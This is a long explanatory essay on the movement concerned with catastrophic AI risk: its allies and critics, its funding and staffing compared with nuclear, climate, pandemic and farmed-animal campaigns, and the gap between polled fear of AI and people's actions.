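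The declaration's stated aim is to keep humans in charge of AI. A teachers' union can support that because it wants teachers rather than software to run classrooms, and a church because it believes people have a dignity that machines lack. Only a few of the 42 are known for demanding a halt. The American Federation of Teachers' support doesn't mean that all of its roughly 1.8 million members oppose superintelligence, and most have probably never heard of the declaration.

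These allies make up for some of the movement's weaknesses shown in the survey data. Since 80% of its people have no religion and hardly any are on the right, the movement will find it easier to reach conservative voters through a Christian organisation than through LessWrong.

Fight for the Future, an American digital rights group that has campaigned against AI in surveillance and war, moved closer to fearing a catastrophe in September. Its director, Evan Greer, said in the group's *Statement* (2026) that people couldn't trust anything the industry's "self-interested billionaires" said, except that their technology was dangerous. Greer thought unregulated AI threatened human rights, "if not humanity itself", and wanted Congress to listen to independent experts instead of the companies.

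Greer also wanted laws that would not undermine open-source AI models, which anyone can download and change. PauseAI would find that condition hard to accept, because nobody can recall a model once it is public. Negotiators of a treaty to halt the training of more capable models would have to decide whether open-source developers must stop too. The two groups agree that the danger is real but could oppose each other's bills.

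The March Against the Machines on 5 December had less to do with catastrophe. Mills, in Auton AI News, names Extinction Rebellion as an organiser alongside Pull The Plug, but Camilla Royle's report in Socialist Worker mentions only Pull The Plug. *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం* (Kumar, 2026) lists both groups among the participants. Extinction Rebellion is named for the climate and ecological crisis, not AI.

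People signing up for the march could join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, according to Pull The Plug. Anyone who mainly feared human extinction from AI would have had to tick "other". One speaker at the rally opposed a data centre in London's Brick Lane because it would speed up gentrification in an area short of housing.

Pull The Plug's *About Us* says that the group isn't "anti-AI". It wants the British government to pay for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and make binding decisions about AI. An assembly could decide to pause AI, or to build it faster with better pay for artists. PauseAI has already decided in favour of a pause and wants a government to carry it out.

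After their joint march in February, the two groups marched separately in the autumn, which let each keep its own message but probably made each crowd smaller.

PauseAI's leaders know that new allies could change what the movement stands for. A mass movement could drift, become partisan or turn against AI in general. They list this among the strongest objections to their work, and say they have designed their organisation to prevent it. The climate movement's organisers have more experience of running large coalitions than PauseAI's leaders do. Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, and the writer Bill McKibben both co-founded the climate group 350.org and signed the statement against Anthropic.

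### Is it a cult?

The best evidence for this description is the Zizians, a group that came out of the rationalist community in California and that reporters have linked to six deaths. Less extreme signs are much more common. Many people in the field work, live and socialise with one another, use words that outsiders don't understand, and expect the world to change completely within a few years.

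Some people have also turned to AI safety after losing a religion. Laiba Rehman, the PauseAI volunteer, told Huck that after losing her faith she began studying biology, hoping to extend human life. She then became convinced that AI would kill everyone first, and she cries about it a few times a week.

Even Amodei made a version of this criticism in January 2026, when he wrote that warnings about AI in 2023 and 2024 had often used language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction", according to SiliconANGLE (2026). But he added that the world was considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023.

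The main reply is that people in this field contradict each other all the time, whereas cult members can't contradict their leader. Soares attacks Amodei, Lifland corrects him, and the two PauseAI groups disagree about approach. People also leave without losing their standing. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and became one of the movement's most admired speakers. The Zizians had broken with the mainstream rationalists years before the killings, so they are poor evidence about the thousands of people who stayed.

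The field as a whole is therefore not a cult, though people who call it one have a fair complaint about its insularity. People who hear the same arguments from all their friends can become too sure of them, even without a leader telling them what to think.

### Is it industry marketing?

As Luccioni and LaCroix argue, warning of catastrophe can also work as advertising, and Anthropic issued such warnings in the weeks before the largest share sale in history. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) asked in September what the companies had to gain from their warnings.

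Critics fault Anthropic for different reasons. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reports that David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, accused the company of "regulatory capture" based on "fear-mongering", meaning that it frightens politicians into passing rules that hurt smaller competitors. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute thinks Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to sell itself and dropped it when it was no longer profitable. In AI Now's *AI Company Anthropic Amends Core Safety Principle Amid Growing Competition in Sector*, Khlaaf also says the company has worried too much about future catastrophes and too little about the harm its chatbot can do now.

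Both criticisms may be partly right about Anthropic. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company answered Coxon's accusations in September by advertising "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". Neither criticism fits the field as a whole. MIRI was warning about superintelligence before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. PauseAI wants to stop the companies from developing their main product, and the Center for AI Safety tried to damage Anthropic's reputation the day before its shares went on sale, which is hard to explain as marketing.

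The description fits some company executives much better than it fits campaigners, but even an executive can believe a warning that is good for business. What a company gives up because of a warning helps show whether the warning is sincere. Fourteen days per model is a small sacrifice, and a long delay to a profitable model would be more convincing.

### Did rich donors manufacture the panic?

Eastman (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, presents the September protests outside OpenAI and Anthropic as manufactured. The details are not strong evidence for this, because Eastman also calls the crowd small, and protesters can buy T-shirts without a billionaire's funding.

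The funding figures are better evidence. Two organisations, funded mainly by three people, supplied nearly four-fifths of the philanthropic money in 2025. Without those donors, many researchers who now warn about AI would have different jobs, and some of the forecasts and reports that journalists quote wouldn't exist. Ahmed and colleagues show how such donations can create a profession based on a small group's beliefs.

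Donors paid for very little of the protest. PauseAI was short of money when September's hacking stories and Coxon's resignation brought in its new supporters, and donors caused neither event. People who oppose data centres near their homes don't need EA grants to do so either.

Rich donors are a large part of the reason the field has about 2,000 full-time workers instead of a few hundred, but they don't explain September's surge. Their funding also doesn't show whether the fear is justified. Governments and foundations paid for most climate change research, but people still have to check the temperature records to know whether the planet is warming.

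## How does the community compare with movements on other risks?

In response to McAleese's estimate of 1,100 FTEs in AI-risk work, a reader compared it with the 690,900 green jobs in the United Kingdom in 2023 to show how tiny it was. The UK figure is more than 600 times the worldwide AI-risk figure, but most of the people in it collect rubbish, install boilers or build wind farms, and few of them would say they belonged to a movement.

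AI-risk work gets about twelve times as much philanthropic money as work on nuclear weapons, but about a tenth of what foundations give to work on climate change. The groups that want AI halted employ roughly as many people as Britain's Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) did in 1985. But CND had more than 100,000 members that year, while PauseAI probably had fewer than 600 dependable volunteers worldwide in mid-2026.

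### What is a green job?

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) defines a green job as employment in an activity that helps to protect or restore the environment. The largest group in its 2023 figures was waste, with 158,400 full-time-equivalent workers. Another 145,800 made, sold or fitted energy-efficient products, such as double glazing and condensing boilers, and 71,100 worked in renewable energy. The ONS's *Developing estimates of green jobs in the UK* (2025) also lists sewage treatment, nuclear power and the repair of household goods.

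The ONS counts green jobs by what people do, regardless of motive. Counts of AI-risk work go by purpose, so a comparable climate count would leave out a bin collector who has never thought about the climate. The AI equivalent of a green-jobs count would include everyone who tests chatbots for errors, moderates content or protects computers from AI-assisted hackers. Nobody seems to have attempted such a count, but the total would surely be many times 1,100.

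The 690,900 figure is also out of date. In March 2026 the ONS estimated 652,100 green FTEs for 2024, which it described as a fall of 10,800 in a year. That implies a revised figure of 662,900 for 2023. The revision removed 28,000 FTEs, about 14 times the size of the world's AI-risk workforce. The whole difference is in waste, where the new figures imply about 129,300 workers in 2023.

Campaign staff are counted in a much smaller category, environmental charities. Energy & Utility Skills' *UK employment in green jobs 2022* (2024) puts 40,400 of the 639,400 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2022 in this category. Even that is too broad, because it includes people who work in conservation and environmental education, such as wardens on bird reserves. If we guess that one in twenty of these people worked on climate campaigns or policy, there would be about 2,000 in the UK alone, as many as work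 on AI risk worldwide.

Asking people about their own jobs can produce an overcount. In mid-2025, 26% of working adults in an ONS survey said that some part of their main job was green. The share fell to 13% when the ONS compared the answers with what people did at work. Only 3% said they always worked on green activities. A survey that asked computer scientists whether they worked on AI safety would need the same kind of check.

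McAleese replied to the reader that it was hard to know what to compare the field with. The Apollo programme needed about 400,000 people, while Isaac Newton worked out the law of gravitation alone. McAleese thought past projects showed that a few thousand talented people could make progress on a major technical problem. He may be right about how many people a problem needs, but a fair comparison with other movements has to start from how many people they have.

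### Six rows and many gaps

Four measures are reasonably comparable: paid staff at campaign and research groups, philanthropic money, members or regular volunteers, and the largest crowd in one place. The AI staff figure excludes people at the three big AI companies and in government because the other rows also exclude companies and governments. A dash means the figure is missing rather than zero.

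| Cause | Paid staff | Philanthropy a year | Members or regular volunteers | Largest demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk | about 1,400 worldwide (December 2026) | $554 million (2025) | 330 to 590 dependable volunteers, PauseAI (mid-2026) | hundreds or about 1,000, London (November 2026) |
| Nuclear weapons, 1980s | 40, CND only (1985) | — | over 100,000, CND only (1985) | 500,000 to 1 million, New York (1982) |
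| Nuclear weapons, now | 7, CND only (2024) | about $45 million (2026) | — | — |
| Climate change | some part of 40,400, UK only (2022) | $6 billion from foundations (2024) | about 3 million Greenpeace supporters (early 2020s) | up to 500,000, Montreal (2019) |
| Pandemics | — | — | — | — |
| Farmed animals | 2,000 to 3,000 worldwide, a rough guess (early 2020s) | $200 million to $300 million (early 2020s) | — | — |

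No column in the table is precise enough to rank the movements. A Greenpeace supporter may only give a monthly direct debit, while a PauseAI volunteer counted here turns up when asked. The movements also have different gaps in their data. Nuclear campaigners left good records of crowd sizes and climate funders publish good records of their funding, but neither movement seems to have counted its staff worldwide.

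### CND at its height and now

CND began in 1958, shrank in the 1960s, and grew again after NATO decided in December 1979 to put new American missiles in western Europe. Kate Hudson, its former general secretary, puts national membership at 4,267 in 1979 and 90,000 in 1984, which means it doubled about every 14 months on average. By 1985 CND had more than 100,000 members and a paid staff of 40.

The groups that want frontier AI halted have about 46 paid staff, or 51 with the AI Futures Project. They are spread across several countries, while CND's 40 worked in one, and CND's local branches and American allies had their own staff. Still, a shortage of employees can't be the main reason the AI campaign is so much smaller. CND had about 2,500 members per employee. Even if only one member in 50 volunteered regularly, it had 50 volunteers per employee. PauseAI had at most about 70 volunteers for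 each of its perhaps eight paid staff.

That last comparison is more favourable to PauseAI than the totals are. Its volunteer numbers are in proportion to its tiny staff, so it may be organising people about as well as CND did, with a fifth of CND's staff. But the one-in-50 figure is invented, and the result would change if CND's members were more active.

People argued about the size of this movement, as they do about PauseAI's. CND claimed 400,000 people in London's Hyde Park on 22 October 1983, and LSE, which holds some of the campaign's archives, puts the crowd at about 300,000. The Conservative politician Julian Lewis, a critic of CND, wrote in *Amnesia over CND Membership* (Daily Telegraph, 1997) that an aerial survey had found fewer than 100,000. Even a crowd just under 100,000 would have been nearly a hundred times the highest figure for PauseAI's November march.

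Lewis also objected to a claim that CND once had 460,000 members. He put the peak at 110,000 and said the larger figure included members of affiliated local groups. Hudson counts 250,000 local members separately from the national ones. Many people must have belonged to both, so the national figure is safer.

By the mid-2000s, CND's membership had fallen about 70% from its peak, to 32,000, according to The Independent's *CND membership booms after nuclear U-turn*. The boom in the headline was a rise in new members after Tony Blair's government backed nuclear power and a replacement for Trident, Britain's nuclear missile system.

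CND had 7.1 full-time-equivalent staff in 2024 and spent £700,738 (about $900,000), according to its *Report and Unaudited Financial Statements* (2025). Fewer than four of those staff worked directly on campaigns. The accounts cover only the central organisation, and CND's Scottish, Welsh and regional groups keep their own. PauseAI spent about $200,000 a year between 2023 and mid-2026, so CND still spends more than four times as much, forty years after its peak.

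CND's accounts don't give its number of members. Subscriptions and regular gifts brought in £333,424, so if the average member paid £20 to £40 a year, CND would have about 8,000 to 17,000 members. Legacies made up more than half of its income in 2024, up from less than a fifth in 2023. People who joined in 1983 are presumably now leaving it money in their wills. PauseAI probably won't receive legacies for some time.

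### The American Freeze

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign is the closest historical match to the campaign for an AI pause, because it asked for much the same thing. Randall Forsberg, a defence and disarmament researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, making and deploying nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, American peace groups were already asking their own government to stop alone. Forsberg told them in December 1979 that most Americans would support a halt that applied to both sides.

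PauseAI likewise asks for a treaty instead of a halt by one country or company. This answers the same objection, that the other side would keep building.

Forsberg and a colleague wrote a plan for 1980 to 1984 to win over the peace organisations first, then the major interest groups, then the general public, and only then enter elections. The safety side of the AI debate spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections before it had much of a public campaign.

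On 12 June 1982, an estimated 500,000 to 1 million people marched through New York to demand nuclear disarmament (Michigan Daily, 1982). Arms Control Association's *The Fight Continues* reports a police estimate of more than 750,000 by mid-afternoon and a million by the end of the day. The organisers timed the march for a United Nations session on disarmament. Many marchers cared as much about poverty or wars in Central America as about disarmament.

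Votes are better evidence of support for the Freeze itself. That year, nine states, 275 city governments and 446 town meetings passed resolutions in favour, according to Outrider, an American foundation that publishes on nuclear weapons and climate. About 18 million people voted on the question, and nearly 11 million (60%) voted yes. No American state has voted on an AI pause, and the local votes of November 2026 were about data centres.

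### Nuclear work lost its biggest funder

Philanthropists now give about $45 million a year to reduce nuclear risk worldwide, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy*, and less than half of that goes to the work most relevant to preventing a catastrophe. If one full-time person costs between $150,000 and $250,000 a year, including rent and travel, the full $45 million pays for 180 to 300 people. AI-risk groups received twelve times as much in 2025, and may receive forty times as much in 2026 if the forecast of $1.78 billion is right.

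The difference in funding between AI safety and nuclear risk is recent. Carnegie Corporation of New York is the largest private funder of work on nuclear risk. It gave just over $160 million between 1983 and April 2025, before adjusting for inflation, according to its *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025). Coefficient Giving alone gave two and a half times that amount to AI safety in one year.

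Nuclear security work used to have another large funder, the MacArthur Foundation. Between 2014 and 2020, MacArthur gave roughly $15 million of the about $47 million the field received each year, according to Toma (2022), *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*. That is about a third, though the foundation put its share nearer 45%. MacArthur then decided to leave the field and spent a little over $30 million on final grants between 2020 and 2023, according to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees*.

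Toma, who had spent more than 15 years in philanthropy, predicted a gap of only about $5 million a year, because Longview was starting a programme of about $10 million. That forecast looks roughly right, but $45 million in 2026 buys over a quarter less than $47 million did in the 2010s. Toma worried more that experts would leave and not come back. MacArthur was also the main supporter of several groups with few other donors, so even a modest fall in total funding could force an organisation to close.

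Nuclear risk work is short of money, judging by grant applications. When five funders, including Carnegie and Longview, invited proposals for nuclear projects, they received nearly 500 and funded 12, with $5.44 million in total, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says the promising proposals came to more than $68 million. Longview also expects to move $350 million to AI safety in 2026, so some grant-makers who see both fields, or their donors, have decided that AI should get far more.

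Counting only philanthropy understates the nuclear effort, however. Longview estimates that the US government spends about $2.3 billion a year on civilian work to reduce nuclear risk, such as arms control and safeguards. Governments pay inspectors and treaty negotiators to do for nuclear weapons what many people would like a future agency to do for AI. The British and European governments employ only about 160 of the 2,000 AI-risk FTEs. If both rows included civil servants, nuclear work would still be much larger than AI-risk work.

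### Climate has far more of everything

Foundations gave $6 billion to slow climate change in 2024, more than twice as much as in 2020 (Menon and Dooley, *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, 2026, an interview about the figures). Including gifts from individuals, the total was between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion, or about 2.1% of philanthropy worldwide (ClimateWorks, *Funding trends 2026*, 2026). AI risk received less than 0.1% of philanthropy worldwide in 2025.

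The $6 billion figure is the better comparison because the AI total is mostly grants by institutions. It is eleven times the AI total for 2025 and about three and a half times the forecast for 2026. If that forecast is accurate, AI risk will have gone from a small cause to a fairly large one in two years, measured by funding.

Much of the climate money pays for work other than campaigning. Foundations gave $840 million to clean electricity in 2024, about 50% more than the whole AI-risk field received in 2025. Food and farming in Africa received nearly $80 million, more than philanthropists gave worldwide to reduce nuclear risk. A grant to help a country plan its electricity grid has no obvious equivalent in AI-risk work, though technical safety research may be the closest.

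Greenpeace, which campaigns on climate change, has about three million supporters, whose small donations provide most of its income of several hundred million euros a year. It takes no money from governments or companies. Its income is about as much as philanthropists gave to the whole AI-risk field in 2025. The people who give a tenth of their income to AI-risk work provide only around $5 million between them.

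The school strikes of September 2019 were the largest climate protests. Organisers estimated that about four million people took part worldwide on 20 September and more than seven million over the following week. Those totals combine thousands of events, some of whose attendance could only have been estimated, and many people must have gone to more than one. A single crowd is easier to compare, and the biggest was probably in Montreal, where organisers claimed 500,000 people. That is at least 500 times as many as marched with PauseAI in November 2026.

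Extinction Rebellion is closer to PauseAI in size and method. It began in London in October 2018, and over a fortnight the following April, police arrested more than 1,000 of its members and supporters for blocking roads and bridges. That is as many people as attended PauseAI's largest march, by the highest estimate of its turnout. Stop AI's blockades have led to a handful of arrests.

### Pandemics and farmed animals

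Pandemic prevention, often called biosecurity, is the cause most like AI-risk work. Most of the people who work on it are researchers and policy specialists, and it has hardly any members or marches. Effective altruists help fund it, particularly through Coefficient Giving, but governments spend far more on it than philanthropists do, mainly on vaccines, disease surveillance and laboratories. Work on the worst pandemics is hard to separate from ordinary public health, but counting everyone who works on infectious disease would repeat the mistake of the green-jobs comparison.

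Covid-19 suggests that a disaster may not create a mass movement to prevent the next one. It killed millions of people and disrupted nearly everyone else's life for two years. The large crowds that marched were mostly protesting against lockdowns and vaccine rules, and no comparable crowd demanded better protection against the next pandemic. An AI disaster might produce the million marchers that Joseph Miller hopes for, but they might be angrier about the government's response than about AI.

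Farmed-animal advocacy is a cause of similar size with some of the same donors. Its funders estimated its worldwide budget at $200 million to $300 million a year in the early 2020s, a large part of it from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Salaries are lower than in AI and many groups work in poorer countries, so if each job costs about $100,000, the money would pay for 2,000 to 3,000 people. That is more than the roughly 1,400 people at AI-risk groups, which have about twice as much money.

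Animal groups do different work. Most of them campaign, for example by pressing supermarkets and restaurant chains to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and researchers are a minority. These groups can ask one company for one change and see within a few years whether it kept its promise. PauseAI wants a treaty among governments, so it can't show donors many small victories along the way. That may be partly why donors who support both causes have funded many animal campaigners but very few campaigners who want AI halted.

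### Three years after the first protest

PauseAI held its first protests in 2023, so it is fairer to compare it with other movements at the same age than at their peak.

Britain's first large street protests against nuclear weapons came in 1957, when a forerunner of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) held one in Trafalgar Square, pictured in London Museum's *Anti-nuclear protests in dangerous times*. That November, activists decided to hold a 52-mile march to the weapons research centre at Aldermaston. Pawel Plonka, a student at the University of Warwick, puts attendance at up to 10,000 for CND's first marches and between 50,000 and 150,000 for later ones, before numbers fell after 1962. By 1960, three years after the Trafalgar Square protest, the crowds were in the tens of thousands, while PauseAI's largest crowd at the same age was about 1,000 at most.

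CND's founders had several advantages, though. The bombing of two Japanese cities had killed more than 100,000 people twelve years earlier, so the founders didn't have to persuade anyone that the weapons worked. Fallout from tests endangered people alive at the time. The campaign against testing already had a full-time organiser, Peggy Duff, who moved to CND when it started. Several members of CND's first committee were famous, including the writer J. B. Priestley.

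We could also count from the first worried experts instead of the first march. American atomic scientists organised to warn the public in 1945, the year of the bombing, and British protesters filled Trafalgar Square twelve years later. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute was founded in 2000, and PauseAI held its first protest 23 years later. AI campaigners have been slow by this measure too, but the machines they feared did not exist for most of those years.

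The Freeze grew faster than CND, but it built on older peace groups. The New York march came two and a half years after Forsberg's speech, and the state votes followed a few months later. The Museum of the City of New York's *Nuclear Disarmament* traces the march to a 1957 meeting in Manhattan that founded SANE, a national committee against nuclear weapons. The movement thus drew its largest crowd 25 years after its first organisation was founded. Quaker and other religious peace groups, which already had members, offices and mailing lists, had published Forsberg's proposal.

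Climate campaigning can be dated from the early 2000s, when small marches began in London, or from August 2018, when Greta Thunberg protested alone outside the Swedish parliament. The London marches first drew around 10,000 people in December 2005, which is the slowest start among these movements and the most similar to PauseAI's. Thirteen months after Thunberg's protest began, millions of people were on strike. In November 2021, just over three years after her protest began and after the pandemic had interrupted campaigning, organisers claimed 100,000 people for the march at the Glasgow climate summit, a fifth of their claim for Montreal.

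PauseAI is smaller than all of these were at the same age, by a factor of perhaps 10 for the early climate marches and 50 or more for CND. But age is a poor predictor of size, because a campaign can stay small for years and then grow very quickly, as the climate movement did, or grow quickly and then shrink, as CND did twice.

### Movements that began with experts

There are about 2,000 full-time equivalents in AI-risk work and at most 590 dependable volunteers for a pause, so the field has more than three paid or full-time people for every regular volunteer. Most movements have more regular volunteers than paid or full-time people. The AI-risk field is made up largely of researchers, as the nuclear and climate movements were at one stage.

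Physicists who had built the bomb were among the first to warn about it. From 1957, philanthropists paid for the Pugwash Conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Longview credits the meetings with helping to shape the test ban treaty of 1963 and the missile defence treaty of 1972. Scientists kept meeting in private while CND held public marches. Forsberg, who started the largest American campaign, was also a researcher.

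Climate scientists had warned governments for decades before the school strikes. The United Nations set up its panel of climate scientists in 1988, thirty years before Thunberg's protest. Their evidence kept improving, but that alone didn't bring out large crowds. The people who brought them out were mostly teenagers, who already met at school every weekday and didn't need an organisation to bring them together.

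Biologists achieved the most without a mass movement. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to stop certain genetic engineering experiments until they understood the risks. Scientists largely complied, and about 140 people met the next year at Asilomar in California to agree on rules. This moratorium is the best precedent for a pause decided by experts, but it lasted less than a year, few laboratories were involved, and little money was at stake. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars on AI, and few of their researchers could stop the work by agreeing among themselves.

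Farmed-animal groups changed in the opposite direction. They relied heavily on unpaid activists for decades, until large donors began paying for professional staff in the 2010s. The mix of people in a movement therefore depends on who funds it, and being researcher-heavy is not just an early stage that every cause outgrows.

Nuclear work is once again done mostly by experts. Toma wrote in 2022 that there were a few poorly funded grassroots groups, a small number of think tanks and a handful of funders. All 12 projects that the nuclear consortium chose in 2026 belong to universities, think tanks and other professional organisations, and none to a campaign with a mass membership. CND gets almost all its money from members and supporters, and its policy is to take none from any agency of a nuclear-armed state. This helps explain both why MacArthur's departure did not affect it and why it has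 only seven staff.

### What brought in the crowds

Fear was part of the reason CND grew. In April 1980, more than 40% of people in a British poll thought a nuclear war was likely within ten years. Bruce Kent, then CND's general secretary, recalled two small office rooms jammed with volunteers and a membership graph that outgrew the wall and continued across the ceiling. PauseAI had a similar surge in September 2026.

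People had been afraid of nuclear war since the 1950s, including in the years when CND had a few thousand members. NATO's decision to deploy missiles gave them something definite to oppose. The missiles were due in 1983 and would be kept at the air bases at Greenham Common and Molesworth. The demand to keep them out was easy to understand, and anyone could go and protest at the gates. Thousands did, and some women stayed at Greenham for years.

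Campaigners for a pause in AI training have no protest site comparable to the nuclear missile base at Greenham Common. The closest is a data centre, which has an address, a planning hearing and neighbours, but most of the neighbours would be satisfied if the developer built it somewhere else. People near Greenham also had local reasons to object, but those who joined the protest at the gate made the same demand as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND).

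The Freeze also benefited from the support of organisations that already had members, including churches, unions, professional bodies and nearly all the peace groups. AI campaigners only began to gain such allies in 2026. A union can gather a large crowd far more quickly than a campaign that has to find its supporters one at a time, if its members care enough to come.

The first missiles reached Greenham in November 1983, despite a large demonstration in Hyde Park a few weeks earlier. The Americans and Russians agreed in 1987 to scrap that whole class of weapon, and all the missiles had left Greenham by 1991. Historians still disagree about how much credit the marchers deserve. Hudson calls the outcome a triumph for popular protest, while Lewis emphasises that the deployment succeeded and that CND then declined.

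It is too early to say that the movement against dangerous AI has missed its chance to draw large crowds. CND held its first big rally against the missiles in October 1980, ten months after NATO's decision, and 80,000 people came. A year later it claimed a turnout of 250,000. PauseAI marched only about ten weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and the ten-month point would be July 2027.

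## What follows from the fact that so few people do this work?

About 2,000 people work full-time on reducing AI risk, and perhaps 450 give it a tenth of their income. Some people conclude from these small numbers that hardly anyone really believes in the danger, others that a group this size can't change policy, and others that each extra person must be unusually valuable. The last argument is the best of the three, but it works only if the extra person does something useful.

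### Would believers give up everything?

The argument from behaviour to belief has two premises:

1. Anyone who really believed that AI might kill everyone would give up almost everything to prevent it.
2. Hardly anyone has given up almost everything.

Few people work or give heavily to stop dangerous AI. If everyone who really believed in the danger would do so, it would follow that hardly anyone really believes in it. But that assumes believers think their own sacrifice would make a difference, know what to do, and would rather make that sacrifice themselves than leave it to someone else.

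The argument that people who do nothing about a danger don't really believe in it also leads to an implausible conclusion about nuclear war. In 1980, more than 40% of people in a British poll thought a nuclear war was likely within ten years, but the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament never had many more than 100,000 national members. By the same reasoning, almost none of the respondents who said war was likely believed it.

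SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) applies a version of the argument to the American public. It argues that if most people held this belief as a conviction, there would be enormous petitions, boycotts and a bloc of single-issue voters. The essay says "Nothing happened" after insiders, chief executives and legislators all raised the alarm in September.

That is too strong, because the essay's main measure of public action is a march of 300 people in London in February, more than six months before the warnings. Tens of thousands of people signed up with PauseAI's British branch in September. The essay also points out that AI was not among the 16 national worries in a Gallup survey in March 2026, but respondents couldn't choose a worry that wasn't listed.

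### What people tell pollsters

Still, the gap between opinion and action is large. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles. In a Public First poll of 2,064 adults for Politico, taken in the week after Jacob Coxon's resignation, 17% thought this outcome "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

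The question was whether AI would destroy humanity someday, so someone could answer "almost certain" while thinking of the year 2300. If all 17 per cent of American adults, about 45 million people, expected AI to kill them soon, it would be hard to explain why only about 2,000 people in the world work on the problem.

Support for a halt also depends on the options a poll offers. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

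Many people who worry about AI worry more about human misuse than about a rogue AI. In the Quinnipiac survey, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

Some poll answers may express political loyalty. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61% among liberals but was 44% among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Liberals may have paid more attention to the evidence, or they may have reacted against President Trump, who called the fear a hoax.

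The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier distinguishes intuitive beliefs, which guide what people do, from reflective beliefs, which people sincerely endorse but seldom act on. The Conversation gives his example of Pizzagate, a false story about a child-trafficking ring in the basement of a Washington pizzeria. Millions of people supposedly endorsed it, but only one man went there with guns to free the children. Another believer left a bad review of the pizza and mentioned bringing their own children.

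Many of the 53% probably believe in AI extinction in this second way. So the argument from behaviour is partly right about the public, since the poll majority is much larger than the number of people with a settled conviction. But this doesn't mean that only about 2,000 people have one.

### Why a believer might leave it to others

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why people who want the same thing often fail to work for it. If a campaign prevents a catastrophe, everyone survives, including those who didn't take part. Each person who takes part gives up their own time or money but gets only a tiny share of the benefit, so people have a reason to leave the work to others. The problem gets worse as the group grows, and everyone alive would benefit from safe AI.

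A rough calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose the field's 2,000 workers together lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The average worker lowers it by one in 200,000:

0.01 ÷ 2,000 = 0.000005

American regulators typically value preventing one death at about $12 million. At that rate, lowering your own risk of death by one in 200,000 is worth $60, which is too little to change careers for. But lowering the risk by the same amount for all 8 billion people saves 40,000 lives on average.

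The calculation doesn't include the probability of extinction, so someone who puts it at 10% gains the same $60 from a career in AI safety as someone who puts it at 50%, unless a larger risk is also easier to reduce. Whether people join is therefore better evidence of how much they care about strangers, and whether they think they can help, than of how frightened they are.

Olson thought large groups could overcome the problem by offering "selective incentives", benefits that only participants receive. Salaries are the obvious example, and they help explain why AI-risk work has more paid staff than regular volunteers. But his theory can't easily explain why hundreds of thousands of people marched against nuclear weapons without being paid.

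### Who went to Mississippi

Friendship explains some of it. For the Freedom Summer project in 1964, civil rights groups recruited volunteers, mostly white students from northern universities, to register Black voters in Mississippi. The work was dangerous, and members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers at the start of the project.

The sociologist Doug McAdam later compared the applications of 720 people who went with those of 241 who withdrew. Those who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work before, and had more and closer ties to other participants. McAdam wrote in his 1988 book, quoted in Milan's *Activism and social linkages*, that the volunteers "were not appreciably more committed" than the people who stayed away.

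This is good evidence that people with the same beliefs can behave very differently. It doesn't show that conviction is unimportant, because everyone in the study had cared enough to apply. People may well have applied out of conviction and then taken part or dropped out because of their friends.

Most people who signed up with PauseAI in September presumably knew nobody else in it, and many had never campaigned before. Given McAdam's findings, we would expect few of them to turn out even if all of them were terrified. People who already work on AI risk often had the ties these newcomers lacked, since many met through effective altruism or the rationalist community.

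McAdam also found that the volunteers who were still active decades later had kept up their links with other activists. If that holds for AI, local groups where new supporters can make friends may help PauseAI more than frightening more people would.

### What disbelief would look like

Choices that would benefit a believer personally, or require almost no sacrifice, are better evidence of whether someone believes AI is dangerous than a refusal to make a large sacrifice. If someone says that AI will almost certainly kill everyone within five years, but keeps paying into a pension they can't touch for thirty, we should doubt that they believe it. Paying into the same pension is no evidence against the sincerity of someone who puts the risk at 10%, because they still think they will probably need the money.

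Using a chatbot is poor evidence that someone doesn't believe AI is dangerous, because one person who gives it up does almost nothing to slow AI and loses a useful tool. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* finds that half of British people use AI every week despite their concerns, and SmarterArticles treats similar behaviour in America as part of the puzzle.

The best test of how seriously a chief executive takes the warnings would be an offer from every rival to slow down together, with reliable checks. Executives usually justify continuing by saying that less careful companies would otherwise take the lead. The offer would remove that reason, so an executive who refused it would either not believe the warnings or not care enough about them.

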